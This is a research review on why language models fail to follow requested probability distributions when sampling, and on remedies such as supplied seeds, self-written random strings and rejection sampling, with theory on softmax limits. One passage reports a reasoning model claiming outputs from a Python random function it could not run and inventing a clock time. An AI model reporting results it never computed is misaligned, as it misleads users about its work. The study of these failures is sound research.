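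This remedy is limited because, in the softmax formula, temperature changes the gaps between logits but not their order. When a model answers with a single token, its favourite digit therefore remains the favourite at any finite temperature. For a two-way choice, some temperature gives the right proportions as long as the answer that should be likelier has the higher logit, but that temperature depends on the prompt. Jang and colleagues measured gaps of 14 and more on some targets. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split takes a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI's interface stops at 2. A temperature near 17 would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens likely. Coronado-Blázquez found nonsense text in 10–15% of GPT-4o-mini's replies even at a temperature of 2.

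### Thinking before answering

A reasoning model could in principle avoid the problem, because its chain of thought contains many sampled tokens, each a source of randomness. The models in these tests mostly didn't use that randomness well. Gu and colleagues reproduce a reasoning summary from Gemini 2.5 Pro that describes an internal random number generator producing a 3 and gives 3 as the final choice, but the model then answered 8. Removing the reasoning didn't help either, as Qwen3-8B then gave 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

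Coronado-Blázquez read the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes ran for several minutes and went through up to 40 candidate numbers. In more than 60% of calls, the reasoning proposed a Python random function, which the model could not run, and sometimes it then reported a result. In about 30%, it proposed using the date or time, which the model didn't have. In one call, the model made up the time 3:14:23 and took the remainder of 23 after division by 5. In about 60% of calls, the model dropped these methods at some point and just picked a number, often a well-known one such as 42 or 73.

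Some of the procedures were also wrong. One chain converted seven imaginary coin flips into a number from 0 to 127, then added 1 to results up to 99 and subtracted 28 from the rest. The chain included the claim that each outcome had its own number, but this rule makes the numbers from 72 to 99 twice as likely as the others, even with perfectly random flips.

### Servers, exam answers and quotas

Gu and colleagues tested their server example on three Gemini models, making 1,024 independent calls to each. The prompt told the model to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit it. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of calls and server B in 30%, and almost never inspected A or D.

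An attacker who always chose the least-inspected server would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 75% against a perfectly random guard. No attacker played the game, and the calculation identifies the least-inspected server from the same data it uses to measure success. This inflates the rates only slightly, since the same method would give about 77% against a perfectly random guard. A real attacker would have to learn the pattern first, but could quickly find a server that the guard inspects once in 1,000 rounds.

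Exam questions gave milder but still large biases. Zhao and colleagues asked six models for 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per call, with the correct answer "evenly distributed among A, B, C, D". GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in 4.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least biased, with shares for the four positions ranging from 16.9% to 36.8%. A single question can't distribute its answer evenly, so a clearer request for a random position might have worked better. Gu and colleagues also found that Gemini models favour C, but their prompt didn't ask for an even spread, so they didn't test whether the models would follow a stated distribution.

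In the census quota task mentioned earlier, each call had to describe one person in a coat, with gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour following stated distributions. GPT-4o made 75% of the people male against a target of 49.5%, and Llama 4 Scout made 97% female. Llama 3.3 gave 96% of its people green coats, although all seven colours should have been equally common. The standard deviation of height ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm, against a target of 10 cm.

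The prompt's sample answer, a Hispanic woman in a blue coat, may have affected these figures. GPT-4o produced no Hispanic people and almost no blue coats in 1,000 replies, possibly because it was avoiding the example. The number of simultaneous quotas was probably not the main problem. When Zhao and colleagues asked five models for one attribute at a time, only one of the 20 combinations of model and attribute passed (DeepSeek-V3.2 on gender), and Llama 4 Scout produced no men.

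Simulated surveys depend on the same ability, although their target distribution is usually implicit. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and asked it each question 50 times per respondent. For 57% of respondent-question pairs, the answer never changed. A survey simulated this way therefore understates how much similar people disagree.

### More recent models

Later tests include newer models but use fewer calls or looser criteria. On UnpredictaBench, with 100 answers per problem, Abaskohi and colleagues report pass rates of 15% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off. Reasoning raised scores somewhat. Several otherwise strong models scored 0% on shuffling lists of at most five items.

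*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for a random integer from −10 to 10. Claude 4.6 gave the same number every time in both languages tested, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast varied their answers moderately. When asked to simulate a fair coin, GPT-5.1 was close to even in Chinese, with 54% heads, but heavily skewed in French and Spanish, so a test in Chinese alone could have missed the bias.

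*Value Leakage* (2026) extends random-choice tests to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and checks the models' reasoning and replies for statements that admit or deny a bias in the choice. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published sampling tests of GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable. The measured error rates therefore come from models at least one generation behind the strongest ones and may not apply to every current model.

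### Do models lack an internal sampler?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models "lack a functional internal sampler". This is well supported as a description of how their 11 models behave under independent requests. The models failed 164 of 165 tests, often by margins far larger than noise could produce, and other groups found the same with different prompts and targets.

The draw always happens in software outside the network, so the phrase is misleading in suggesting that the model lacks a component. A model that gave the right probabilities would pass all of these tests without a new component. The experiments show that the probabilities are wrong, usually because they are too concentrated.

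Llama 4 Scout's success on the coin test is only weak evidence that it can follow a prescribed probability. Its share of ones was within about 2 percentage points of the reference, but Zhao and colleagues tested only one probability, 0.7. A model that produces about 70% ones regardless of the prompt would also pass. Repeating the test at 0.3 and 0.5 would show whether the model follows the instruction.

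Zhao and colleagues write in their limitations section that the results "do not constitute an impossibility proof for future architectures or training paradigms". That caveat should also cover present architectures, because none of the 11 models that failed was trained specifically for this task, as far as their developers have disclosed.

There is also some evidence that the models have the information they need. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), an overview of calibration failures, notes that a model can correctly state the probability of a biased coin while its token probabilities fail to match it. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 when it drew one answer per call and 0.03 when it wrote out the distribution. However, the prompt already contained the probabilities, so the model could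 copy them. Their survey experiment is a fairer test because the prompt didn't give the answer. GPT-4o's average distance from the real results on 100 survey questions was 0.22 when it was asked directly for the distribution of public opinion, and 0.46 when Jang and colleagues added up its answers for 100 simulated people.

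## Which step fails, tested by supplying the randomness

To answer "heads" 70% of the time, a model has to know the target distribution, obtain something random and convert it into an answer. A skewed histogram of its answers cannot show which step failed, but an experimenter can test a step by doing it for the model and checking whether the errors disappear.

Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why models fail on simple targets, since a model can recognize correct samples even when it doesn't produce them. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) used a Python program to draw 100 zeros and ones for each of 11 probabilities. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether each set of draws came from a coin with each of those probabilities. It reliably rejected the wrong coins and made only minor errors on the right ones. When the researchers replaced Python's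 draws with Llama's own answers to requests for the same probabilities, it accepted the matching coin far less often, except at probabilities of 0 and 1.

### Converting a supplied number

Gu and colleagues tested conversion through seeded sampling, as in the earlier example of the seven colours. Suppose the supplied random number is 0.64 and the options are left, right, up and down, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The method is to lay the probabilities end to end:

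| Option | Probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| right | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| up | 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| down | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 |

The number 0.64 lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so the answer is "up". A uniform random number falls in each interval with a probability equal to the interval's length, so over many draws "up" is the answer 30% of the time. Qwen3-32B wrote out the same four intervals for this target and, given 0.3366, correctly answered "right".

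For a Gaussian target, the models used the inverse of the cumulative distribution function, which turns a probability u into the value that a Gaussian draw falls below with probability u. Given 0.02501, a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1, Qwen3-32B started from the known value of −1.96 for 0.025, corrected it slightly using the curve's slope, and returned −24.9598, which is right to four decimal places. For a mixture of two Gaussians with weights 0.4 and 0.6, Gemini 3 Pro used 0.6394 to select the second Gaussian, rescaled the number's position between 0.4 and 1 to 0.3990, and used the result to draw from that Gaussian. This is valid because a uniform number that falls in an interval is still uniform within it.

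Gu and colleagues ran the conversion test on six sizes of Qwen3. The table gives p-values for the match with the target, where a value below 0.05 counts as a failure:

| Parameters | Uniform digits 0 to 9 | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

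All four models probably got a p-value of 0.23 because they received the same list of numbers and applied the same rule, multiplying by ten and rounding down, which would give identical digits and counts. If each model had instead produced its own random digits, even perfect samplers would get four p-values that agree to two decimals only about once in a million times, since such p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The published examples fit the shared-list explanation, because 0.6394… appears in prompts for both Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro and is the first number that Python's generator returns for the seed 42. The value 0.23 therefore depends on which numbers happened to be in that one list, and the agreement between models is better evidence of accurate conversion than the p-value itself.

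In the Gaussian column, the 32-billion-parameter model's p-value of 0.78 doesn't show that it was the most accurate. An exact conversion keeps the numbers in order, so the KS statistic for the answers equals the one for the supplied numbers. If the models were all given the same list, exact conversions would all have the same p-value. The three largest models got 0.29, 0.21 and 0.78, so in that case at least two of them made arithmetic errors, though these were too small to make them fail the test.

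Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters convert a supplied random number into a sample well for both target distributions, but they miss the same targets by a very large margin when no number is supplied. The step they fail at is therefore obtaining the random draw, since a supplied number turns sampling into a problem with one right answer.

### Simulating or calling a random number generator

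Ordinary software gets its random numbers by calculation. A pseudorandom number generator starts from a number called the seed and applies a fixed formula that scrambles it. Gu and colleagues gave models the code of such a generator and a different seed in each call, and had them work through it without running any code:

state = (1103515245 × seed + 12345) mod 2³¹

digit = state mod 10

"Mod" means the remainder after division. The seed 1000 gives the state 1,856,145,921, and so the digit 1. Qwen3-1.7B got 21% of digits right, while Qwen3-4B got 93%, Qwen3-8B 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%.

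The resulting digits passed the chi-square test, with p-values of 1.00 for Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These values are suspiciously high, since a p-value that rounds to 1.00 means the counts were more even than in at least 99.5% of truly random samples. The seeds probably explain this. Gu and colleagues suggest using each sample's index plus a constant, and their example seeds run from 1000 to 2023, which fits 1,024 consecutive values. Because the multiplier and the added constant are both odd, the digit is odd when the seed is even, and vice versa. Consecutive seeds would therefore produce alternating odd and even digits. The models did the arithmetic well, but an opponent who knew the order of the calls could always predict whether the next digit would be odd or even.

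The models failed when the target was Gaussian, because the code then needs two uniform numbers. The first is computed from a small seed, but the second requires multiplying two numbers of nine or ten digits. In one published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to multiply 1,103,515,245 by 444,797,859. The product is 490,841,218,349,860,455, but the model wrote 490,886,191,097,864,355. Its overall accuracy on Gaussian draws was below 5%.

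Simulating a generator also requires a seed. When Gu and colleagues asked the models to choose their own seeds, the models picked some more often than others, and the bias returned. In one response, Qwen3-14B used 1234. A generator always gives the same output for the same seed, so if a model picks the same seed in 60% of calls, at least 60% of its answers will be identical.

Running real code has a similar weak point. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a tool that runs Python. The models wrote sensible code that called Python's random functions, but their answers were still strongly biased. The researchers suspect that the tool reset the generator to a fixed seed before each run. They then told the models to set the seed themselves, for example from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did this consistently and sampled well, while the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes failed to set the seed. Calls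 made at almost the same moment could still give related results. Gu and colleagues recommend a tool that keeps one generator running between calls, which would avoid these problems.

### A random string written by the model

In String Seed of Thought, the model writes its own random string, so it needs no supplied number or tool. Misaki and Akiba tell the model to use the whole string in its calculation. To simulate a fair coin flip, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a 32-character string starting with "7fG2#kL9". It found 13 characters with odd codes, which made the sum of the codes odd, and answered "tails".

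For unequal probabilities, the model often used a rolling hash, which updates a running total with each character. For a coin with 30% heads, DeepSeek-R1 multiplied the total by 256 for each character, added the character's code and kept the remainder after division by 100. The final total was 29. Totals from 0 to 29 meant heads, so the model answered "heads".

Misaki and Akiba compared the method with a plain prompt that also asked for reasoning. They took 100 answers at a time and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the average total variation distance for a 30/70 coin and for nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the others with 8% each:

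| Model | Coin, plain prompt | Coin, string | Nine options, plain prompt | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Software generator | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

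A model that always gave the most likely answer would score 0.30 on the coin and 0.64 on the nine options. By that comparison, several models hardly varied their answers with the plain prompt. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the software generator, while GPT-4o improved greatly but was still clearly biased.

The evidence for continuous targets is weaker. With 100 answers from DeepSeek-R1, the average KS statistic for uniform numbers between 0 and 1 fell only from 0.220 without the string to 0.187 with it. A perfect sampler averages about 0.09 and exceeds 0.163 only 1% of the time, so a typical run with the string would still fail the test at the 1% level.

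### Why a biased string can give a fair choice

The strings are visibly not random. Misaki and Akiba print three that all contain the pair "!p", which would be very unlikely in truly random text. The calculation can still give a nearly fair result because it combines many small uncertainties.

In the earlier example, each character independently has an odd code with probability 0.7. With one character, the sum of the codes is odd 70% of the time, which is 20 percentage points from a fair 50%. With two, the sum is odd when exactly one code is odd, which happens with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, or 8 points from fair. Each extra character multiplies the gap by 0.4, so it falls to 3.2 points with three characters and 1.3 with four.

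Misaki and Akiba prove a general version for M equally likely options, where M is a prime number and the model takes the remainder of the sum after division by M:

TV ≤ ½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ) + sampling error

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between a uniform distribution and the distribution of the i-th character's remainder. The product shrinks as the string grows if most of the dᵢ are below ½. The sampling error affects even a perfect generator. For unequal probabilities, the model can draw from a larger uniform range and divide it among the options, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the numbers from 0 to 99.

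The proof assumes that characters are independent, but a language model chooses each character based on the earlier ones. In 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, the remainders of nearby characters were close to independent. When codes were classed only as odd or even, the joint distribution for neighbouring characters was within 0.02 of independence in total variation distance. This check covers only pairs of characters, so it can't rule out longer patterns.

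A second theorem allows dependence between characters. It assumes that every character has probability at least δ whatever came before, and that the hash function is a random choice from a suitable family. Its guarantee is loose. The measured strings averaged 45 characters from an alphabet of 167, and in the less favourable contexts the rarest character had about a tenth of the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. With these values, the theorem bounds a fair coin's deviation from fair at about 13 percentage points with 95% confidence, before sampling error. The measured results are much better, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

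The experiments also show a drawback of longer strings that the theorems don't account for. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's total variation distance fell from 0.45 with strings of 8 characters to 0.14 with 24, then rose to 0.26 with about 140. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to arithmetic errors, which become more likely as the calculation gets longer.

These results are compatible with the biased seeds that Gu and colleagues found, because the outcome depends on how often the model repeats its whole seed. A short number such as 42 or 1234 can come up in a large share of calls, and no later calculation can turn identical seeds into different outputs. A long string repeats much less often. Even if someone could guess each of 44 characters with 80% accuracy, the most likely string would appear only about once in 18,000 calls.

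The advantage disappears if the calculation ignores most of the string. QwQ-32B started 947 of 1,000 strings with "7", and in 50 responses it used only the first character to choose between heads and tails. Of those 50 strings, 45 started with "7", and they gave 43 tails and 2 heads. A calculation can also discard information less obviously. In the rolling hash above, 256 and 100 are both multiples of 4, so the total's remainder after division by 4 depends only on the last character. This matters little for a 30/70 split of 100 numbers. But if a model flipped a fair coin by taking the same hash's remainder after division by 2, the last character alone would decide the result.

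The method also requires the model to carry out its own calculation correctly. On a fair coin, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B did worse with the method than with the plain prompt. A version of Qwen3-4B with more reasoning training improved on all five tasks, so size alone doesn't decide whether the method works.

### Filtering fair coin flips

Xiao and colleagues supplied part of the randomness and left the rest to the model. Their method, verbalized rejection sampling, adapts a standard statistical technique. To produce ones with probability 0.7, it works as follows:

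1. A program flips a fair coin and gets 1 or 0.
2. The prompt describes the target and the fair coin, gives the result of the flip, and asks the model to accept or reject it.
3. If the model accepts, the flip becomes the answer. If it rejects, the program flips again and sends a new request.

The correct rule accepts a result x with probability P(x)/(M × Q(x)), where P is the target distribution, Q is the fair coin's distribution and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Here M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the model should always accept a 1 and accept a 0 with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 43%. In 140 flips, it would accept all of the roughly 70 ones and about 30 of the roughly 70 zeros, so about 70% of the accepted results would be ones.

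The researchers tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 accepted answers for each and four wordings of the target. The average error per target, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Direct sampling | Verbalized rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.8 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.1 | 5.4 |

With 100 answers per target, even a perfect sampler would average about 3.1 points of error, so sampling noise accounts for much of the remaining error in the better models.

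Accepting 43% of zeros is itself a biased coin flip, yet the answers improve. One reason is that the model only has to make a random decision about zeros, since it should always accept ones. If it accepts 53% of zeros instead of 43%, the share of ones falls from 70% to about 65%, so a 10-point error in the decision becomes an error of about 5 points in the answers. Xiao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and credit most of the gain to the algorithm. The bound guarantees the least improvement for targets near 0 or 1.

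Much of the improvement also comes from the program's coin flips. A model with no randomness of its own would always give the likelier answer when asked directly, and as a filter it would accept a flip whenever the correct acceptance probability is at least one half. Using it as a filter would still cut its average error from 25 points to about 14, purely because the program supplies varied flips. Llama behaved this way in one published response. It calculated an acceptance probability of one third, wrote that it had no random number generator, and rejected the flip because one third is less than one half.

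An ablation, a test that removes part of a method, supports this reading. Xiao and colleagues always showed the model a 1 and measured how often it accepted, so no outside randomness remained. Llama's average error was 11.7 points, lower than with direct sampling but about twice that of the full method. When they also told Llama to calculate M correctly, the error rose to 18.3 points. GPT-4.1-nano did worse in the first version of the test than with direct sampling. The prompt's wording therefore helps some models, but not reliably and not because it leads them to the right formula.

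### Limit removed or bypassed

Supplying a number or calling a generator bypasses the limit, since software outside the model makes the random choice. Verbalized rejection sampling bypasses part of it. String Seed of Thought is harder to classify. Its only randomness comes from the usual token sampler, yet the frequencies of its final answers can come close to the target. The induced distribution takes into account everything the model writes before its answer, so DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B do follow the stated distribution with this prompt on some tasks with a short list of options, even though the same weights fail with a plain prompt. This is strong evidence against the claim that existing models cannot do the task at all.

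The method doesn't fix direct sampling, however. A model that must answer with a single token can't write a string first, so it still has to give "heads" a probability of 0.7. The sampler makes a new random draw at every token, but when the model answers directly, its probabilities are so concentrated that most of this randomness has no effect on the answer. Writing a string first gives the randomness many more chances to affect the answer.

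Each remedy has drawbacks. A direct answer can take one token, while String Seed of Thought needs a string and a written calculation for every choice. In verbalized rejection sampling, the expected number of calls per answer equals M, which is at most about two for a coin but can be much larger for other targets. Xiao and colleagues also tested the number of heads in five flips, using a fair coin's count as the proposal, and M reaches 32 in that test when the target coin always lands heads. Tools take less computation per draw but can fail in other ways. In one test by Misaki and Akiba, DeepSeek-R1 often called the random number tools with wrong names or arguments.

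The remedies are also less useful when the prompt doesn't list the options. Misaki and Akiba asked DeepSeek-R1 for eight replies to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as naming a horse or writing a short story. The average number of distinct replies rose from 4.7 to 6.2 with String Seed of Thought, and to 6.0 when the prompt supplied a random string. These requests have no stated distribution, so the test measures variety, not whether the replies came up in the right proportions.

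## Whether the transformer architecture can represent the required distributions

When a model answers directly, the network itself has to output the right probabilities. Weights that do this exist for coins, dice and short lists of options, and those of the final layer are simple enough to write down. If no such weights existed, the failure would be a fundamental limit in the strictest sense.

Suppose the embedding that the backbone passes to the linear head contains two numbers, g and c, and the head computes a logit of c + g/2 for "heads", c − g/2 for "tails" and 0 for every other token. Setting g to ln(p/(1 − p)), the gap derived earlier, gives the right odds for any p between 0 and 1. With c = 20 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, all the other tokens together get about 0.01% of the probability. A similar construction with m numbers covers every distribution over m fixed options. The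 backbone still has to read p from the prompt and compute g, but g is a smooth function of p, and ordinary neural network layers can approximate such a function closely.

### Numbers spelled digit by digit

The earlier example of choosing a number from 1 to 10 digit by digit extends to a uniform choice from 1 to 100. Twelve of the numbers begin with 1 (1 itself, 10 to 19, and 100), and eleven begin with each of the other digits. The full set of probabilities is:

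| Written so far | What comes next |
|---|---|
| nothing | "1" with probability 12/100, each of "2" to "9" with 11/100 |
| "1" | "0" with probability 2/12, each of "1" to "9" with 1/12, stop with 1/12 |
| a single digit from "2" to "9" | each of "0" to "9" with probability 1/11, stop with 1/11 |
| "10" | "0" with probability 1/2, stop with 1/2 |
| any other two digits, or "100" | stop with probability 1 |

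After "1", the digit "0" needs twice the weight of any other continuation because it leads to both 10 and 100. The probability of 100 is then 12/100 × 2/12 × 1/2, which is 1/100 as required. The required gaps between logits are small. At the first digit, the logit of "1" has to exceed the others by ln(12/11), about 0.09, and after "1" the logit of "0" has to exceed the others by ln 2, about 0.69.

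A small error at one step also causes only a small error in the distribution of final answers. If a model chose the first digit evenly from 1 to 9 and got everything else right, the distribution of its answers would have a total variation distance of less than 0.01 from the target.

The same method works for any list of answers with stated probabilities. The probability of the next token is the total probability of the answers that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability of the answers that begin with the text so far. For numerical distributions, the cumulative distribution function supplies these totals. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses the fact that strings with the same beginning are neighbours in alphabetical order, so their total probability is the difference between two values of the cumulative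 function. For example, a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 begins with "0." about 34.1% of the time and with "0.6" about 3.2% of the time. After "0.", the digit 6 should therefore have a probability of about 9.5%. Software can calculate such values quickly for standard distributions, so having to write digits in order does not prevent a model from representing them.

### The softmax bottleneck

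Some vocabularies have a separate token for every number up to 999. Choosing a number uniformly from 1 to 100 then takes a single draw, and the final layer has to give all 100 tokens the same high logit.

This layer does limit which logits the model can produce. Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, has embeddings of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The head multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix, so 4,096 numbers determine all 128,000 logits, and most lists of logits are impossible whatever the embedding. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

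The output head can prevent a model from representing some simple distributions. The head's weights for each token are a point in space, and the embedding is a direction. A token's logit is higher the further its point lies in that direction. Suppose the space is two-dimensional and four tokens lie at the corners of a square. Two opposite corners have equal logits only if the embedding points along the other diagonal, and then one of the remaining corners has a higher logit than both. No embedding can therefore make those two tokens equally likely and more likely than the other two. According to Zucchet and colleagues, Chang and McCallum identified this kind of failure in 2022 for words whose points surround the points of other words.

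Zucchet and colleagues prove that a head can, for every choice of k tokens, make those tokens equally likely and all the others negligible if and only if the embedding has at least 2k dimensions. The theorem assumes that the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens and more tokens than the embedding has dimensions.

The proof that 2k dimensions are enough uses a polynomial. Give each token its own number t and use the powers t, t², …, tʰ as its weights. The logit is then a polynomial in t, and the embedding contains its coefficients. To favour the tokens numbered 2 and 5, use

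logit(t) = −(t − 2)²(t − 5)²

This polynomial is zero at 2 and 5 and negative everywhere else. With six tokens numbered 1 to 6, tokens 2 and 5 each get a probability of about 49.1%. Doubling every logit raises that to 49.98%, and larger multiples bring it as close to 50% as desired. Each favoured token adds 2 to the polynomial's degree, and the constant term doesn't matter because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so k favoured tokens need 2k dimensions.

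Ten equally likely digits therefore need an embedding of 20 numbers, and 100 equally likely number tokens need 200. Llama 3 8B's embeddings have 4,096. In a real network, a slight error in the embedding could make the probabilities unequal. Another construction in the same paper tolerates small errors and needs an embedding whose length is proportional to k × ln(d/k), where k is the number of equally likely tokens and d is the vocabulary size. For ten digits and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that expression is about 95. The theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, but it would have to exceed 40 before Llama's embedding was too short.

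The softmax bottleneck therefore can't explain why models fail to simulate a coin flip. It could matter for an even choice among several thousand arbitrary tokens, since 4,096 dimensions are guaranteed to be enough for every set of k tokens only up to k = 2,048. Above that size, a fixed head can't represent every possible set, though particular sets may still be easy. For example, an embedding of all zeros makes the entire vocabulary equally likely.

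### How many distributions fit in one network

A head that can produce any one of these distributions may still be unable to store a different one for every context. Zucchet and colleagues estimate how many it can store by writing the head's weights as a sum of terms, one per context, each pairing the context's embedding with its target logits. Given one of these embeddings, the head returns the right logits plus interference from the other contexts. With n contexts and k equally likely tokens in each, the interference has a variance of about nk/(hd). The right logits can be distinguished from the interference only while this variance is small, so the number of contexts the head can store is proportional to hd/k.

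They also prove an upper bound on the number of contexts, n, that any head of this kind can store, and it matches the estimate up to logarithmic factors. The head has h × d adjustable weights, which can produce only a limited number of assignments of favoured tokens to contexts, so beyond a certain n almost every random assignment is impossible. In experiments with h and d both equal to 128, trained heads could store about 1,030 contexts with k = 4 (roughly 25% of hd/k) and, depending on the training procedure, between 340 and 385 with k = 16 (roughly 35%).

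For Llama 3 8B, hd/k is about 52 million when k is 10. That figure is optimistic because a context counts as stored if the right k tokens have the highest logits, even when their probabilities are uneven. Halving the error allowed in the probabilities roughly halves the number of contexts that the researchers can guarantee. The calculation also assumes random embeddings and unrelated targets. But a backbone that recognises requests for a random digit can give them all the same embedding, and the head then has to store only one distribution for them.

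The errors of small transformers give further reason to doubt that limited capacity causes the biased coin flips. The researchers trained these models on text in which each word depended only on the previous two, so they knew the true probabilities. When the models got an ambiguous context wrong, they assigned probability to words that should have had none, which made their output too random. The assistants in the coin and digit tests mostly err in the opposite direction, giving one or two answers far too often.

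Storage is thus a strict limit only for a network of fixed size that has to hold a huge number of unrelated distributions, and a larger network can hold more. Zucchet and colleagues also find that ambiguous distributions are slower to learn and have noisier training signals. This makes suitable weights harder to find, but does not show that none exist.

### Results for whole transformers

The results so far take the backbone's embeddings as given. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) considers the entire network and proves that a transformer can represent any n-gram model exactly. An n-gram model chooses each symbol with probabilities that depend only on the previous n − 1 symbols. The procedure for spelling a number from 1 to 100 is a 3-gram model, because the last two symbols, counting a start marker, determine the probabilities for the next one.

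Their proof uses hard or sparse attention, which lets a transformer ignore earlier tokens completely. Standard transformers use soft attention, which gives every earlier token some weight. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) points out that the theory does not directly cover standard transformers, although the weight on irrelevant tokens can be very small.

Yang and colleagues identify all the distributions that one type of idealised transformer can generate. In this type, each attention step reads exactly one earlier position, and the network has no separate encoding of positions. These transformers generate exactly the same distributions as counter-free automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states, each with its own probabilities for the next symbol, and each symbol determines its next state. It is counter-free if repeating any string eventually stops changing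 its state, so it can't count in cycles.

The five rows of the table above are the states of such an automaton, which can't cycle because every number ends after at most three digits. The idealised transformer can therefore produce the uniform choice from 1 to 100 exactly if its output layer can assign probabilities of zero. With an ordinary softmax, it can come as close as desired.

The same theory implies that these transformers can't produce some distributions. For example, they can't generate only the strings with an odd number of 1s, because that requires switching between two states each time a 1 appears. They also can't exactly reproduce some processes with a hidden choice. Suppose a program picks one of two differently biased coins and flips it until tails comes up. Each head makes it more likely that the program picked the coin that is more likely to land heads, so the probability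 of another head keeps rising, and no finite set of states can match it exactly.

Both examples depend on strings of unlimited length. If answers have a maximum length, an automaton can have a separate state for every possible beginning of an answer, so it needs no cycles. The number of states can be enormous, so this only shows that a large enough network exists. Yang and colleagues leave open what happens with position encodings, more precise attention and chains of thought. Their results don't rule out a transformer representing any of the distributions over short answers in the sampling tests.

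Training can also find weights that represent a large uniform distribution. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on 10% of the numbers from zero to two million, written out in words. The model had 256-dimensional embeddings and 6.3 million parameters, over a thousand times fewer than Llama 3 8B. When the training numbers were drawn uniformly, the KL divergence between the target and the model fell to 0.0038, so the total variation distance was at most about 0.04. The model also learned a distribution in which larger numbers were steadily more likely, and one whose probabilities depended on the last digit.

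The network failed when the probabilities depended on a number's remainder after division by 3, and spread its probability evenly instead. Following that pattern requires combining all the digits before choosing the last word. This resembles the cyclic counting that the idealised transformers can't do, but numbers up to two million have at most seven digits, so an automaton without cycles can compute the remainder. The failure is therefore evidence about how hard the pattern is to learn.

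The model trained on the uniform distribution also assigned far too much probability to some short numbers, such as "one". The step-by-step calculation suggests why. Of the numbers in this range, 1,101,101 begin with the word "one", and only one of them ends there, so the network should stop after "one" about once in 1.1 million cases. "One" constantly appears as part of longer numbers, and Ranga and colleagues found that the numbers with inflated probabilities were those that often appear inside others.

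The network learned these fixed distributions from its training data. They show that a small transformer can represent a nearly uniform distribution over two million outcomes, but not whether it can produce a new distribution whenever a prompt describes one.

### Which distributions a prompt can draw out

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) kept existing models' weights fixed and searched for inputs that would produce a given next-token distribution. They used four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. Their most flexible method placed five adjustable embeddings before the model's output and tuned them by gradient descent to minimise the KL divergence from the target. These "soft prompts" need not correspond to any words.

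The targets were random distributions over the whole vocabulary with different amounts of entropy. Targets with very low or very high entropy were easiest to match, and those in between were hardest. For Llama 3.2 1B, the error at low entropy was close to zero. The maximum entropy for Llama's vocabulary is almost 17 bits. A 70/30 coin has only 0.88 bits, which puts it among the easy targets. Ten equally likely digits have 3.3 bits, so they belong there less clearly.

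Moderate-entropy targets were easier when a few tokens had much more probability than the rest. Distributions produced by a language model were also easier than random ones with the same entropy, even when they came from a different model or when the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the tokens. The shuffling result suggests that the shape of the distribution matters as well as the tokens involved.

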